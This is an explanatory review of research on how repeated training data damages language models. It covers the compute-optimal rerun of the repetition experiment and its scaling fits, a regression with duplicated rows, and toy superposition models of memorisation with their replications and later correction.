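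The edit affected other abilities to different degrees. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions answered from memory and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. Its loss on general text rose by about 0.18 nats per token. That is close to the 0.2-nat gap that Hernandez and colleagues assumed between models of 400 and 800 million parameters, so the edit substantially weakened the model. The high scores on questions answered from the prompt suggest that using context depends largely on other weights, but the researchers edited only MLPs and did not test for competition among attention heads.

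Attention heads take part in memorisation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant heads from three models reduced verbatim recitation by 44% to 94% while preserving their general language performance. The memorised text seemed to depend on many heads. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, disabling a single attention head stopped recitation in the smaller models of the open Pythia family. Memorisation could therefore compete with induction heads, but neither experiment measured this.

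There is also evidence that memorisation builds on general abilities. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the circuits a model used to generalise appeared to be subsets of those it used to memorise. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 100 short stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories shown once. When they removed the neurons most responsible for memorising the repeated stories, the model also got worse at predicting new ones. Random token sequences were easier to remove. Sharing components with memorised text is not always harmful, since loss on the repeated stories and on new ones fell together during training, and the model did better than one trained without the repeated stories.

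Ghosal and colleagues also developed a way to separate the two. They reserved some MLP neurons as "sinks" and activated a fixed subset of them for each training document, while the remaining neurons learned from every document. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks after training closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text. Validation loss stayed close to that of ordinary training.

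The same method could test the 2022 explanation. A researcher could train one model with sinks and one without, both at the worst repeat count, then compare how well they copy. If the pool harms copying by taking over shared MLP neurons, the model with sinks should copy better. Competition within the attention heads would need a separate test, because the sinks are only in the MLPs.

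## The same experiment at compute-optimal budgets in 2026

Hernandez and colleagues, who gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, put a rerun at compute-optimal budgets first on their list of future work. In their 2026 rerun, Chudnovsky and colleagues, a group based mostly at Stanford, kept the repeated-token fraction at 10% and measured the harm in wasted compute. (Their introduction gives the 2022 budget as 300 billion tokens, but a later passage has the correct figure.)

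### What the rerun changed

The team trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, built on the design of the open Qwen3 models. The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. A model with N parameters trained on

T = 20 · OT · N tokens,

where OT is a multiplier and OT = 1 is the compute-optimal amount of the Chinchilla study. At OT = 1, the smallest model saw 680 million tokens and the largest 6.9 billion. The multiplier ranged from 0.25 to 4, although the 153-million-parameter model stopped at 2 and the largest model ran only at 1.

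The repeated pool consisted of whole documents, each inserted R times and shuffled in with the rest, so it held about 2 · OT · N / R tokens. R went as high as 20,000. The researchers tested every model on the same 150 million held-out tokens.

The experiment used exact copies, so it doesn't cover translations and other near-duplicates. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that these act more like exact copies as models improve. Each setting had a single training run, and the evidence for a peak is that it recurs across 25 combinations of model size and budget. Chudnovsky and colleagues report only the loss at the end of training, so their results can't show whether test loss rose and fell within a run, as it did in 2022 when 90% of the tokens were repeated.

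### A small rise in loss and a large waste of compute

Test loss was again highest at an intermediate repeat count. At its peak, it was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. Loss fell by less than it had risen as the repeat count increased further, and in some sweeps it barely fell. The peaks were only 0.7% to 2.7% above the higher of the two ends of each curve.

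These percentages look modest for a paper with "destroys" in its title. Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that they understate the cost, because a language model needs a great deal of extra compute to lower its loss slightly. They fitted a curve to the six models trained at OT = 1 without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 · C^−0.317,

where L is the test loss in nats and C is the training compute, estimated as 6 · N · T operations. They then used the curve to find how much compute a run without repetition would need to reach a damaged model's loss. Dividing that figure by the compute actually spent gives the compute-equivalent gain, and one minus this ratio is the compute-equivalent loss.

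The largest model, for example, used about 1.4 × 10^19 operations at OT = 1, for which the curve predicts a loss of 2.93 nats. According to the fit, more compute can't remove 2.365 of those nats, so only 0.56 are reducible. At the worst repeat count, the compute-equivalent gain was 0.67, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.01. The total loss rose by 2.6%, but the reducible part rose by 13.5%. Because the exponent is only 0.317, each 1% rise in reducible loss is equivalent to losing about 3% of the compute. At that repeat count, the model had about the same loss as a run with two thirds of its compute, or as a 282-million-parameter model trained on the optimal budget for its size.

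If the repeated text had taught the model nothing and done no other harm, it would have wasted roughly a tenth of the compute. The worst settings wasted more than this at every size, so repetition made the models worse at predicting other text, as it had in 2022.

The table gives the compute-equivalent loss at the worst repeat count for OT = 1. The last column uses the fitted curve to convert this loss back into nats.

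| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute-equivalent loss | Implied rise in test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 48 million | 0.96 billion | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 63 million | 1.3 billion | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 93 million | 1.9 billion | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 153 million | 3.1 billion | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 344 million | 6.9 billion | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Chudnovsky and colleagues conclude that the damage from repetition grows with model size. This is true when damage is measured in wasted compute, but the implied rise in loss more than halves from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models are on a flatter part of the loss curve, where a smaller gap in loss takes more compute to close. For a developer paying for a training run, compute is probably the more relevant measure.

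The figure of 0.33 is imprecise. The curve has three parameters and is fitted to six points, which it matches to within about 0.015 nats. An error of that size would change the compute-equivalent loss by about five percentage points for the largest model and by less than two for the smallest. The paper says that estimates for smaller models are less certain because those models are closer to the floor of 2.365 nats, but its own curve puts them much farther from the floor than larger models. However, the largest model's estimate doesn't depend on extending the curve beyond the data, because its damaged loss falls between the losses of two models trained without repetition.

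### The worst repeat count falls as models grow

The smallest model did worst when its pool appeared about 1,400 times, and the largest when its pool appeared about 155 times. At OT = 1, this corresponds to pools of about 50,000 and 4.5 million tokens. The peaks were broad, so the team fitted a bell curve to each sweep on a logarithmic scale of repeat counts and took its centre as the worst repeat count. A power law fitted to these centres gives

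R_peak = 2.31 × 10^10 · N^−0.96.

So doubling a model's size roughly halves the worst repeat count. If the budget per parameter stays the same, doubling the size also makes the worst pool nearly four times as large.

Training for longer hardly changed the repeat count at which harm peaked. The 2022 experiment left open whether the repeat count matters in itself or only because it sets the size of the repeated pool, and this result helps answer that. If the budget grows fourfold and the most harmful repeat count stays the same, the most harmful pool must be four times as large. For a given model, then, harm seems to depend more on how often each document is repeated than on how many documents are repeated. This is evidence against the simplest capacity explanation, in which harm peaks when the pool takes up a particular share of what the model can store. If that explanation were right, the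 most harmful pool would stay the same size in a run four times as long, so the most harmful repeat count would be four times as high.

The 2022 results support the same conclusion. For a model with 34 million parameters, the 2022 formulas put the damage band between about 250 and 8,700 repeats, with a logarithmic midpoint near 1,500. The rerun's worst repeat count was close to that midpoint, even though its token budget was almost 150 times smaller. For 344 million parameters, the 2022 band runs from about 70 to 2,750, and the new peak of 155 is inside it, towards the lower edge. At 800 million parameters, the new formula gives 66 repeats, while Hernandez and colleagues observed roughly 100. The two sets of results agree well, given how coarse the measurements are.

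### Where the formula breaks down

The formula can't hold for much larger models, because at about 62 billion parameters it gives a repeat count of one, which means no repetition. It is already doubtful at about 30 billion parameters, where it implies that the most harmful arrangement is to take text equal to 5% of the training tokens and show it twice.

Chudnovsky and colleagues recognise that the worst repeat count would eventually fall below one. They suggest that for very large models the trend should be read as a sign that memorisation capacity grows faster than compute, and not as an exact prediction. Even this reading goes too far. Their fits for the size of the worst pool are

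D_peak = 7.58 × 10^−10 · N^1.84 and

D_peak = 5.49 × 10^−12 · C^0.93.

With an exponent of 0.93, the worst pool grows slightly more slowly than compute but faster than the token budget, which grows with the square root of compute when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. The pool must therefore outgrow its tenth of the budget at some point, which is enough to produce the breakdown. The abstract that Chudnovsky and colleagues published with the ICML conference leaves out the claim about compute.

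The fits also place the breakdown at different model sizes. At OT = 1, the first of the two pool formulas reaches one repeat at about 164 billion parameters instead of 62 billion, because some runs are missing from the experiment. At a fixed budget per parameter, a worst repeat count that falls as N^−0.96 implies a worst pool that grows as N^1.96. But the two largest models have no runs at the highest budgets, where pools are biggest, which lowers the fitted exponent to 1.84. A fourth formula, which predicts the worst repeat count from compute alone, doesn't reach one repeat until about 20 trillion parameters. It does not distinguish compute used for longer training from compute used for larger models, although only model size moved the peak.

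How to count parameters is also uncertain. The smallest model has 34 million, but 29 million of them are in the tables that convert tokens to and from the network's internal representation, and only 4.9 million are in the layers between. In the largest model, about half the parameters are in those layers. Total size therefore grows tenfold across the experiment while the layers grow 34-fold. If only the parameters in the layers count, the two end points give an exponent of about −0.62, close to the −0.50 and −0.56 of the 2022 band. The formula would then reach one repeat at more than 500 billion parameters. The largest measured model has only 344 million, so neither extrapolation is a sound basis for deciding how to train a frontier model.

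### Low repeat counts

Most developers who deliberately repeat data train on it only a few times, far from the double descent peaks in these models. Two later studies tested this range of repetition with tokens per parameter held fixed, and neither found large models unusually vulnerable to it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with half of the tokens from a repeated pool. Showing the pool twice raised loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte of text at any model size. Showing it eight times raised loss on web text by 0.032 for the smallest model and 0.022 for the largest. On code, the increases were 0.034 and 0.027.

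This seems to conflict with a peak that moves towards lower repeat counts as models grow. With all parameters counted, the 2026 formula gives a worst repeat count of roughly 600 for the smallest of these models and 40 for the largest. Eight repeats is much closer to 40, so one might expect the larger model to suffer more. The two results may still be compatible. The height of the peak, in nats, also fell with model size in the rerun, and a smaller rise in loss can still waste a larger share of compute. The experiments also repeated different fractions of the data, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues used a small amount. Chai and Xiong's fits for partly repeated data stop at 32 repeats, so they cover only repeat counts where damage is still rising.

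Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, used more than 100 tokens per parameter and repeated one specialised source in each run. In one test, they fixed the share of mathematical text and filled it with documents shown once, twice or four times, which matches the rerun's design at its mildest settings. Loss on scientific papers and news hardly changed. They also found that the best repeat count for each source, judged by loss on held-out text of the same kind, was between about three and six. This count rose slightly with model size, whereas the worst repeat count in the rerun fell steeply as models grew. The best and worst counts needn't move together, but the result is another reason to doubt that two repeats would badly damage a very large model.

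### A regression with duplicated rows

Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, using ordinary least squares on a dataset where some rows appear several times.

Each output is a weighted sum of many inputs, with no random noise, but the learner sees only m of the inputs. The hidden inputs contribute an error e that the learner can't predict. Let the variance of e be 1. The training set has n examples that appear once and d others that appear r times each.

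In least squares, the mistake in the fitted weights is the inverse of one sum over the rows multiplied by a second sum. The first adds up x·xᵀ, where x is a row's list of visible inputs, and measures how much evidence the data contain in each direction. The second adds up x·e, where e is the row's error.

Now suppose that one example appears r times. Its copies add r·x·xᵀ to the first sum, as r different examples with the same visible inputs would. The errors of r different examples would partly cancel, so their total would have a variance of r. The copies share the same hidden inputs and therefore the same error e, so their total error is r·e, with a variance of r². The learner therefore gives one piece of evidence the weight of r.

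The expected squared error on new data is 1, which no learner could avoid, plus an excess of

trace[(U + rD)⁻¹ (U + r²D) (U + rD)⁻¹].

Here U is the sum of x·xᵀ over the rows that appear once, D is the same sum over a single copy of each repeated example, and the trace adds up the error over all directions. If the unrepeated rows contribute evidence u in some direction and a repeated example contributes c per copy, the error in that direction is

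(u + r²c) / (u + rc)².

The numerator contains the shared errors and grows with r². The denominator contains the apparent evidence, with r inside the square. As r grows, the expression approaches 1/c, the error from relying on that one example alone.

### A worked example

The calculation below is an approximation that does not appear in the paper. It takes 900 unrepeated rows and 50 visible inputs, each with variance 1. Another 100 row slots hold repeated examples, so there are d = 100/r different ones. The unrepeated rows contribute evidence of about 900 in every direction, and each repeated example contributes about 50 per copy in its own direction. If the repeated examples are nearly at right angles to one another, the excess error is about

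(50 − d)/900 + d · (900 + 50r²)/(900 + 50r)².

With r = 1 there are 100 examples spread over all 50 directions, and the excess is simply 50/1,000.

| Copies of each example, r | Different repeated examples, d | Error per affected direction | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0016 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0058 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0109 | 0.075 |
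| 100 | 1 | 0.0144 | 0.069 |

As the number of copies grows, the error in each affected direction rises and the number of affected directions falls. At first the error per direction rises faster than the number of directions falls, so the total error rises. Once the copies outweigh the unrepeated rows, the error per direction levels off towards 1/50, and the total falls with the number of directions. Leaving the 100 slots empty would give an excess of about 0.056, so the learner would have done better without the duplicates in every repeated case in the table.

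At the peak, the five repeated examples affect only a tenth of the 50 directions but raise the excess error by more than half. Repeated examples can pull the fit towards their own chance features without using much capacity, which is one possible explanation for why a pool that should have needed so little of it did so much harm in 2022.

The learner is also far from fitting its whole training set, which has 1,000 rows for 50 weights. As the number of copies rises, it fits the repeated examples more closely, eliminating about half of their error at 20 copies and about 85% at 100. The peak in the toy model therefore comes partway through memorisation, whereas in the 2022 models it came as the training loss on the pool approached zero.

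The approximation is least accurate at five copies, because 20 random examples in 50 dimensions overlap noticeably. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that their exact formula closely matched simulations. In both, with a tenth of the rows repeated, efficiency was lowest at an intermediate repeat count and partly recovered at extreme ones.

### What the regression leaves unexplained

The toy model explains why there is a peak better than it explains where the peak falls. In the approximation, with many more rows than visible inputs, the peak is near r = n/m, where the copies of an example carry about as much weight in its direction as all the unrepeated rows together. The number of visible inputs, m, represents model size, so if the data grow in proportion to the model, n/m and the worst repeat count stay the same. In the language models, however, the worst repeat count fell about ninefold from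 the smallest model to the largest.

The toy model also wrongly predicts the effect of longer training. Giving the same learner four times as many rows would make the worst repeat count about four times as high and leave the size of the worst pool unchanged, whereas in the language models the repeat count stayed about the same and the pool grew. Chudnovsky and colleagues say their formulas depend only weakly on the number of unrepeated rows, and they take this as a match for the language models. But their main simulations enlarge the pool at a fixed repeat count, so the total amount of repeated data changes. When the repeated share stays at a tenth, as it did for the language models, the size of the worst pool hardly depends on the amount of data.

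The difference may come from something specific to how networks learn. Least squares solves directly for the best fit to all its rows, so the toy does not model how many exposures a learner needs to memorise an example. If larger networks need fewer exposures, their peak would move to lower repeat counts even with the same number of tokens per parameter, and its position might depend little on the length of the run. Chudnovsky and colleagues did not measure this, and they describe the regression as an explanatory toy that omits attention, depth, the optimiser and discrete tokens.

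## A toy model that stores data points instead of features

The regression with duplicated rows produces a peak, but it has no hidden layer, so it can't show how a network stores a memorised example. Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a very small network in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). The network's weights represented individual training examples when data were scarce and general properties of the data when they were plentiful, with test loss peaking in between.

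### Five features in two dimensions

The network comes from an earlier paper from the same company, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, a feature is a property of the input, such as a text being about music. A network represents the feature as a direction in its activations, which are the numbers it calculates in a hidden layer. The stronger the feature, the further the activations move in that direction.

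A hidden layer of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. Networks with such a layer, trained on five features, represented only the two most important when all five were present in every input. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. If five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours 72° away and two others 144° away. When one feature is present with strength 1, reading along its neighbours gives cos 72° = 0.31 and reading along the other two gives cos 144° = −0.81, though all four values should be zero. The network passes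 its outputs through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes the two negative errors. A negative bias, a constant added before the ReLU, can remove the 0.31 errors as well, but it also weakens the true signal.

This works only if overlapping features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features spaced 120° apart. If only one is present, a network can recover it exactly, but if all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it adds. Rare features add little interference, so a network can represent more of them.

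### Why memorised examples suit superposition

Henighan and colleagues consider how a language model might recite memorised passages word for word. Storing the passages in superposition should take far fewer neurons than dedicating one neuron to each passage to detect it and trigger the right continuation. Superposition should work well here because a stretch of text will almost never match two memorised passages at once, and a passage that occurs in one training example is about as rare as a feature can be.

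A data-point feature is a direction that stands for one training example, while a generalising feature stands for a property that many examples share, including unseen ones. Data-point features have a further advantage because a memorised example always appears at the same strength. A generalising feature can be strong or weak, and a bias large enough to suppress interference from neighbouring features also erases its weak values. This limits how tightly a network can usefully pack generalising features.

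### The experiment

Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a typical input contained about ten features. The researchers then scaled every input to length 1, meaning that its squared values added up to 1. The network compressed an input x into a hidden vector h = Wx and tried to reconstruct the input as

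x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W holds the weights and b holds one bias per feature. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, added up over features and averaged over examples. In the main experiment, the hidden vector had only two dimensions. The network therefore had 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases, but everything it retained about an input had to fit into two numbers.

With two hidden dimensions, a single plot can show everything the network represents. Each feature has a direction, given by its column of W, and each training example has a hidden vector in the same plane.

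Elhage and colleagues had given their networks unlimited new data. Henighan and colleagues instead used fixed training sets of T examples and varied T. Each of the 50,000 updates used all T examples, so each network made 50,000 passes over its data, the opposite extreme from a language model trained in one pass.

The researchers chose conditions that make memorisation easy to see. With features this rare, only about 1% of pairs of examples share a feature, and all other pairs are exactly orthogonal (at right angles). Giving the examples equal lengths also helps, because the network uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct. Henighan also had to tune the training settings carefully. Two-dimensional networks often got stuck in poor solutions, so in some experiments the team trained several from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

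### How a polygon can store every example

When the training set was small, the feature directions were scattered messily, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, this arrangement can store any number of examples without error if their input vectors are orthogonal and equal in length.

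A short calculation shows how. Suppose that no two training examples share a feature and that every hidden vector has length r. When the network receives one example, the signal for each stored example is r² times the cosine of the angle between the two hidden vectors. The correct example gets r², and its nearest neighbours get r² · cos(360°/T). If the biases subtract exactly the neighbours' signal, the ReLU sets every wrong example to zero. The correct one is left with r² · (1 − cos(360°/T)), which must equal 1 for a perfect reconstruction. This requires

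r² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)).

| Training examples, T | Neighbour's signal as a share of the correct one | Required length of hidden vectors, r |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.978 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.99998 | 225 |

As the polygon gains corners, the differences between examples shrink, and the network needs larger weights to magnify them. *Alternative models of superposition* reports a similar result for features, with no clear limit on how many a toy network could store when its inputs never overlapped.

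### Measuring how the network divides its space

To track what a network represents, Henighan and colleagues used a measure called dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced for features. For a training example i, it is

D_i = |h_i|² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²,

where h_i is the example's hidden vector, ĥ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the example. The denominator measures how much all the examples together point along the same line. An example at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, while two examples in opposite directions on one line have 1/2 each.

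In a regular polygon, every hidden vector has length r, so each term in the denominator is r² times a squared cosine. With three or more corners, the squared cosines average 1/2. The denominator is therefore r² · T/2, and

D = r² / (r² · T/2) = 2/T.

For a pentagon, the cosines are 1, 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice. Their squares add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The length r cancels out, so the measure can identify a polygon whatever its size. The same formula works for features, with the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors. Shi and colleagues explain that the features' dimensionalities add up to at most the number of dimensions. The same limit applies to examples, and the polygon reaches it, since its T examples each have a dimensionality of 2/T, for a total of 2.

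### From data points to features

Henighan and colleagues trained four networks at each dataset size, each on a different random training set, and averaged their test losses. On small training sets, the examples' dimensionalities followed 2/T closely, while the features' dimensionalities were low. On large training sets, five features had high dimensionalities and their directions formed a pentagon. The network largely did not represent the other 9,995 features. Most examples contained at most one of the five, so the hidden vectors also formed a pentagon, with outliers for the few examples that contained more.

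The five features had noticeably lower dimensionalities than the expected 0.4. The researchers attribute this to the 9,995 ignored features, each of which adds a little to the denominator. If each ignored feature had a vector only 2% as long as those in the pentagon, the dimensionality of the five would fall to about 0.22.

Between these extremes, neither pattern was clear, and the average test loss had a bump. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the original results, puts the start of the middle range at about 700 examples and the start of the generalising range at about 5,000. At 700 examples, each feature has appeared less than once on average, and each example shares a feature with about seven others. This overlap means exact memorisation is no longer straightforward, but the network has little evidence about any single feature. At 5,000, a typical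 feature has appeared five times in different combinations, so the network can separate it from the features that appear with it.

The bump was small in absolute terms. Jermyn reports that the original test loss peaked at about 1.01. This is slightly worse than the loss of a network that always outputs zeros, which would be exactly 1 because every input has length 1.

The other two ranges are also close to 1. In the polygon calculation, a new input matches each stored example only weakly, so the biases suppress the match and the output is almost always zero. The pentagon's loss can't be much lower, because each feature accounts for only a ten-thousandth of an input's squared length on average. Reconstructing five features perfectly would lower the loss by 0.0005, and setting the other outputs to their average values would lower it by a similar amount. The experiment shows that what the network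 stores changes, but the height of the bump can't be used to estimate how much memorisation would harm a useful model.

### Large weights

The hidden vectors and feature directions grew longer as examples were added, peaked at around 30 examples, shrank rapidly in the middle range and then levelled off. The overall size of the weights and biases followed the same trend. The early growth fits the polygon calculation, in which r rises from 1.2 at five examples to 6.8 at 30, while arranging features in a pentagon does not require the vectors to be lengthened in this way.

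The optimiser, AdamW, may explain why the growth stopped there. It moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rates over the whole run add up to about 25, so a bias can't move much further than that. In the calculation, storing 30 examples exactly requires biases of about 14 for a feature of typical strength, while storing 100 requires about 160. A network could still arrange 100 examples in a polygon, but its reconstructions would be imperfect.

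Least-squares weights also become very large near the interpolation threshold, but they peak at the same point as the test error. In the toy network, the vectors were longest at about 30 examples and the middle range began at about 700, so large weights alone don't account for the bump.

### Model size, weight decay and training length

To check whether the bump occurred only in two dimensions, the team varied both the number of hidden dimensions and the number of examples, again training four networks for each combination. The resulting map of test loss had regions where larger networks did worse and regions where more data increased the loss. These correspond to the model-wise and sample-wise double descent described by Nakkiran and colleagues. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions trained much more consistently, so the poor solutions that two-dimensional networks sometimes reach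 can't fully explain the bump.

In networks with four hidden dimensions, weaker weight decay and more passes over the data each made the bump larger. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.01 to 1.0 removed the bump. These results agree with the earlier work on image classifiers and least squares.

The polygon calculation suggests why such strong weight decay works. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, AdamW can increase a parameter w by at most about η per step, while weight decay shrinks it by ηλw. These cancel when w reaches 1/λ, so at λ = 1.0 no parameter can grow much beyond 1. In two dimensions, weights of that size can store about eight examples exactly. Networks with four dimensions should store more because they can spread examples further apart, but their weights have the same limit.

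### A peak without label noise

Nakkiran and colleagues found their clearest peaks in classifiers trained on false labels. The toy network has no false labels because its target is its input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the noise to the compression. A linear map that compresses 10,000 features into two numbers loses information even when the features are very rare, so some reconstruction error is unavoidable.

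The rest of each input is effectively noise to a network that can represent only a few features. On a small training set, the network can reduce its training loss by fitting this noise separately for each example, but the fit is useless for new inputs. The hidden inputs in Chudnovsky and colleagues' regression had the same role.

With exact arithmetic and perfectly orthogonal examples, the toy network could fit any number of them, and there would be no interpolation threshold. In practice, the threshold depends on how much the examples overlap, how large the weights can grow and how long training lasts.

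### The "naive" theory and its limits

Based on these results, Henighan and colleagues propose a "naive" theory that a model memorises and overfits when it uses data-point features instead of generalising ones. They expect the theory to be too simple but think it may lead to useful principles. They describe the study as very preliminary and leave open whether the theory applies to real models.

The exact shapes are probably the least general part of these findings. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model, and Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives and correlated features produce different arrangements. The theory requires networks to store examples when data are scarce and shared properties when data are plentiful, but it doesn't require them to form pentagons.

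Two other kinds of network show this change. One is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns as stable states and returns to them from nearby starting points. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) reports that when such a network had few training examples for its size, those examples were stable. With more, they stopped being stable, and the network then learned the features they were built from. With still more, both the training examples and unseen ones became stable. The earlier loss of stability resembles the unclear middle range of the toy network.

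*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network that removes noise from images. It proves that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples point in sufficiently different directions, one locally optimal solution has a scaled copy of each example in its weights. A network trained on five photographs of faces stored them this way, while one trained on 10,000 captured statistics of the whole set. The result supports the contrast between storing examples and storing general properties. But each example in the proof has its own hidden unit, so the result doesn't show whether networks pack examples into superposition.

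Chris Olah, one of the toy model's developers, looked for memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He used a modified dimensionality measure because real examples also activate generalising features. Most training images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be oddly drawn. Olah called the evidence that they were memorised far from conclusive, though he found the interpretation tempting. An unusual image could also score highly because it has a rare feature that the network represents normally.

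Some indirect evidence suggests that language models use superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the losses of toy networks with strong superposition fell as a power law in the number of hidden dimensions, and the losses of real language models seemed to follow a similar law. Shi and colleagues accept this as an empirical connection but say researchers have yet to establish the mechanism. The similarity also doesn't show that language models store memorised passages in superposition.

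Another difference is that the toy network memorises its whole training set or none of it, whereas the 2022 language models memorised a small repeated pool while learning from new text. Zhang and colleagues predict that a network trained on uneven data will store examples from sparse regions and learn general properties where examples are abundant. Jermyn saw a similar mixture when he repeated individual examples in the toy model's training set, and each memorised example replaced a generalising feature.

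## Replications and a correction of the toy model

Before publishing the toy model, Henighan and colleagues showed their results to outside researchers, whose replies they included below the paper. Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn had each repeated the experiment, and both saw test loss rise and then fall as the training set grew. Six months later, Jermyn and two of the original team corrected the paper's account of what happens at intermediate training set sizes.

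### The two replications

Jermyn's two-dimensional networks went through the same three ranges as the originals, but the numbers were very different.

| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the middle range | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Start of the generalising range | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss in the middle range | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

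A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. A loss of 5,000 corresponds to outputs about 70 times as long as the inputs they should reproduce. Jermyn's largest biases were also roughly three times those of the original networks. This fits the polygon calculation, where storing more examples takes larger weights. Large weights magnify any chance resemblance between a new input and a stored one, which can make the outputs far too long.

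Neither side found the cause of the discrepancy. The original team suspected a difference in training settings and weren't worried, because they cared that the transition existed, not where it occurred.

Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each ten times as common. The bump reappeared at about a tenth of the dataset size, with similar arrangements of features and examples. He also saw the bump with other loss functions, including the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and after adding a ReLU between the layers. He concluded that double descent is fairly regular and likely to appear in many settings, though he tested only small networks trained on synthetic data.

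### When networks switch to features

Jermyn also asked what determines the dataset size at which networks begin to learn features. The original team suggested two possibilities. Weight decay may keep the weights too small to store more and more examples, in which case stronger weight decay should make networks begin to learn features at a smaller dataset size. Or a network may have to see each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can separate that feature from the ones that happened to appear with it.

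Changing the weight decay did not move the switch. Jermyn then varied how rare the features were. If a feature is present with probability p, a training set of T examples contains it about pT times. Networks trained at very different values of p all switched when pT was roughly 10. In the original set-up p is 0.001, so this rule predicts a switch at about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 at which the original networks switched and the 20,000 at which Jermyn's did.

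Strong weight decay removed the bump in the original four-dimensional networks. This is compatible with Jermyn's result, because weight decay can limit how badly a network performs before the switch without changing how much evidence about each feature the switch requires. Jermyn was still cautious about the rule. The curves lined up less well for networks with more hidden dimensions, and he couldn't explain why the features' dimensionalities declined as the training set grew further.

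### One example repeated five times

At the original team's suggestion, Jermyn put extra copies of single examples into the training set. Two or three copies had no noticeable effect. With more copies, the networks stored a mixture of examples and features. In one run with 30,000 training examples, an example that appeared five times got its own direction alongside four general features, and the fifth feature disappeared.

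A rough calculation, which Jermyn did not make, suggests why the change comes after three copies. Every input has a squared length of 1, so reconstructing an example perfectly saves 1 unit of loss each time it occurs. With k copies among 30,000 examples, this lowers the average training loss by k/30,000. A general feature accounts for about 1/10,000 of an input's squared length on average, so reconstructing it perfectly lowers the average loss by at most 1/10,000, or 3/30,000. With more than three copies, using a direction for the repeated example therefore reduces the loss more than using it for a general feature. The calculation ignores interference and assumes perfect reconstruction, which the real networks do not achieve.

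Hernandez and colleagues proposed the same trade-off for language models, in which memorising a repeated pool lowers the average training loss but worsens performance on everything else. But the toy result is limited evidence about language models. Losing one of five features raises the toy network's test loss by about 0.0001 at most, while repetition in the 2022 experiment halved a model's effective size. Training also passes over the toy network's whole dataset 50,000 times, so the repeated example differs from the others only in its relative frequency, whereas the language models were trained only once on the text outside the repeated pool. Jermyn did not report how test loss varied with the number of copies, so his result can't show whether an intermediate number does the most harm.

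### The July 2023 correction

Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan published the correction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of short notes whose contributors ask readers to treat them like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The middle range had worried the three researchers because they understand neural networks in terms of features that correspond to directions in superposition, and the networks in that range didn't seem to fit.

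They trained networks with a variety of learning rates and concluded that the unclear middle range was an artefact of failed optimisation, as training had often stopped at poor solutions. The lowest-loss solution they found memorised the training data for sets of up to about 500,000 examples, a hundred times the size at which the original networks had begun to generalise. Beyond that point, a network that represents general features fits the training set better.

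The best solution changes abruptly at 500,000 examples. Both solutions exist on either side of that point, but their training losses cross there. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink, and the kind of network that achieves it changes. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition.

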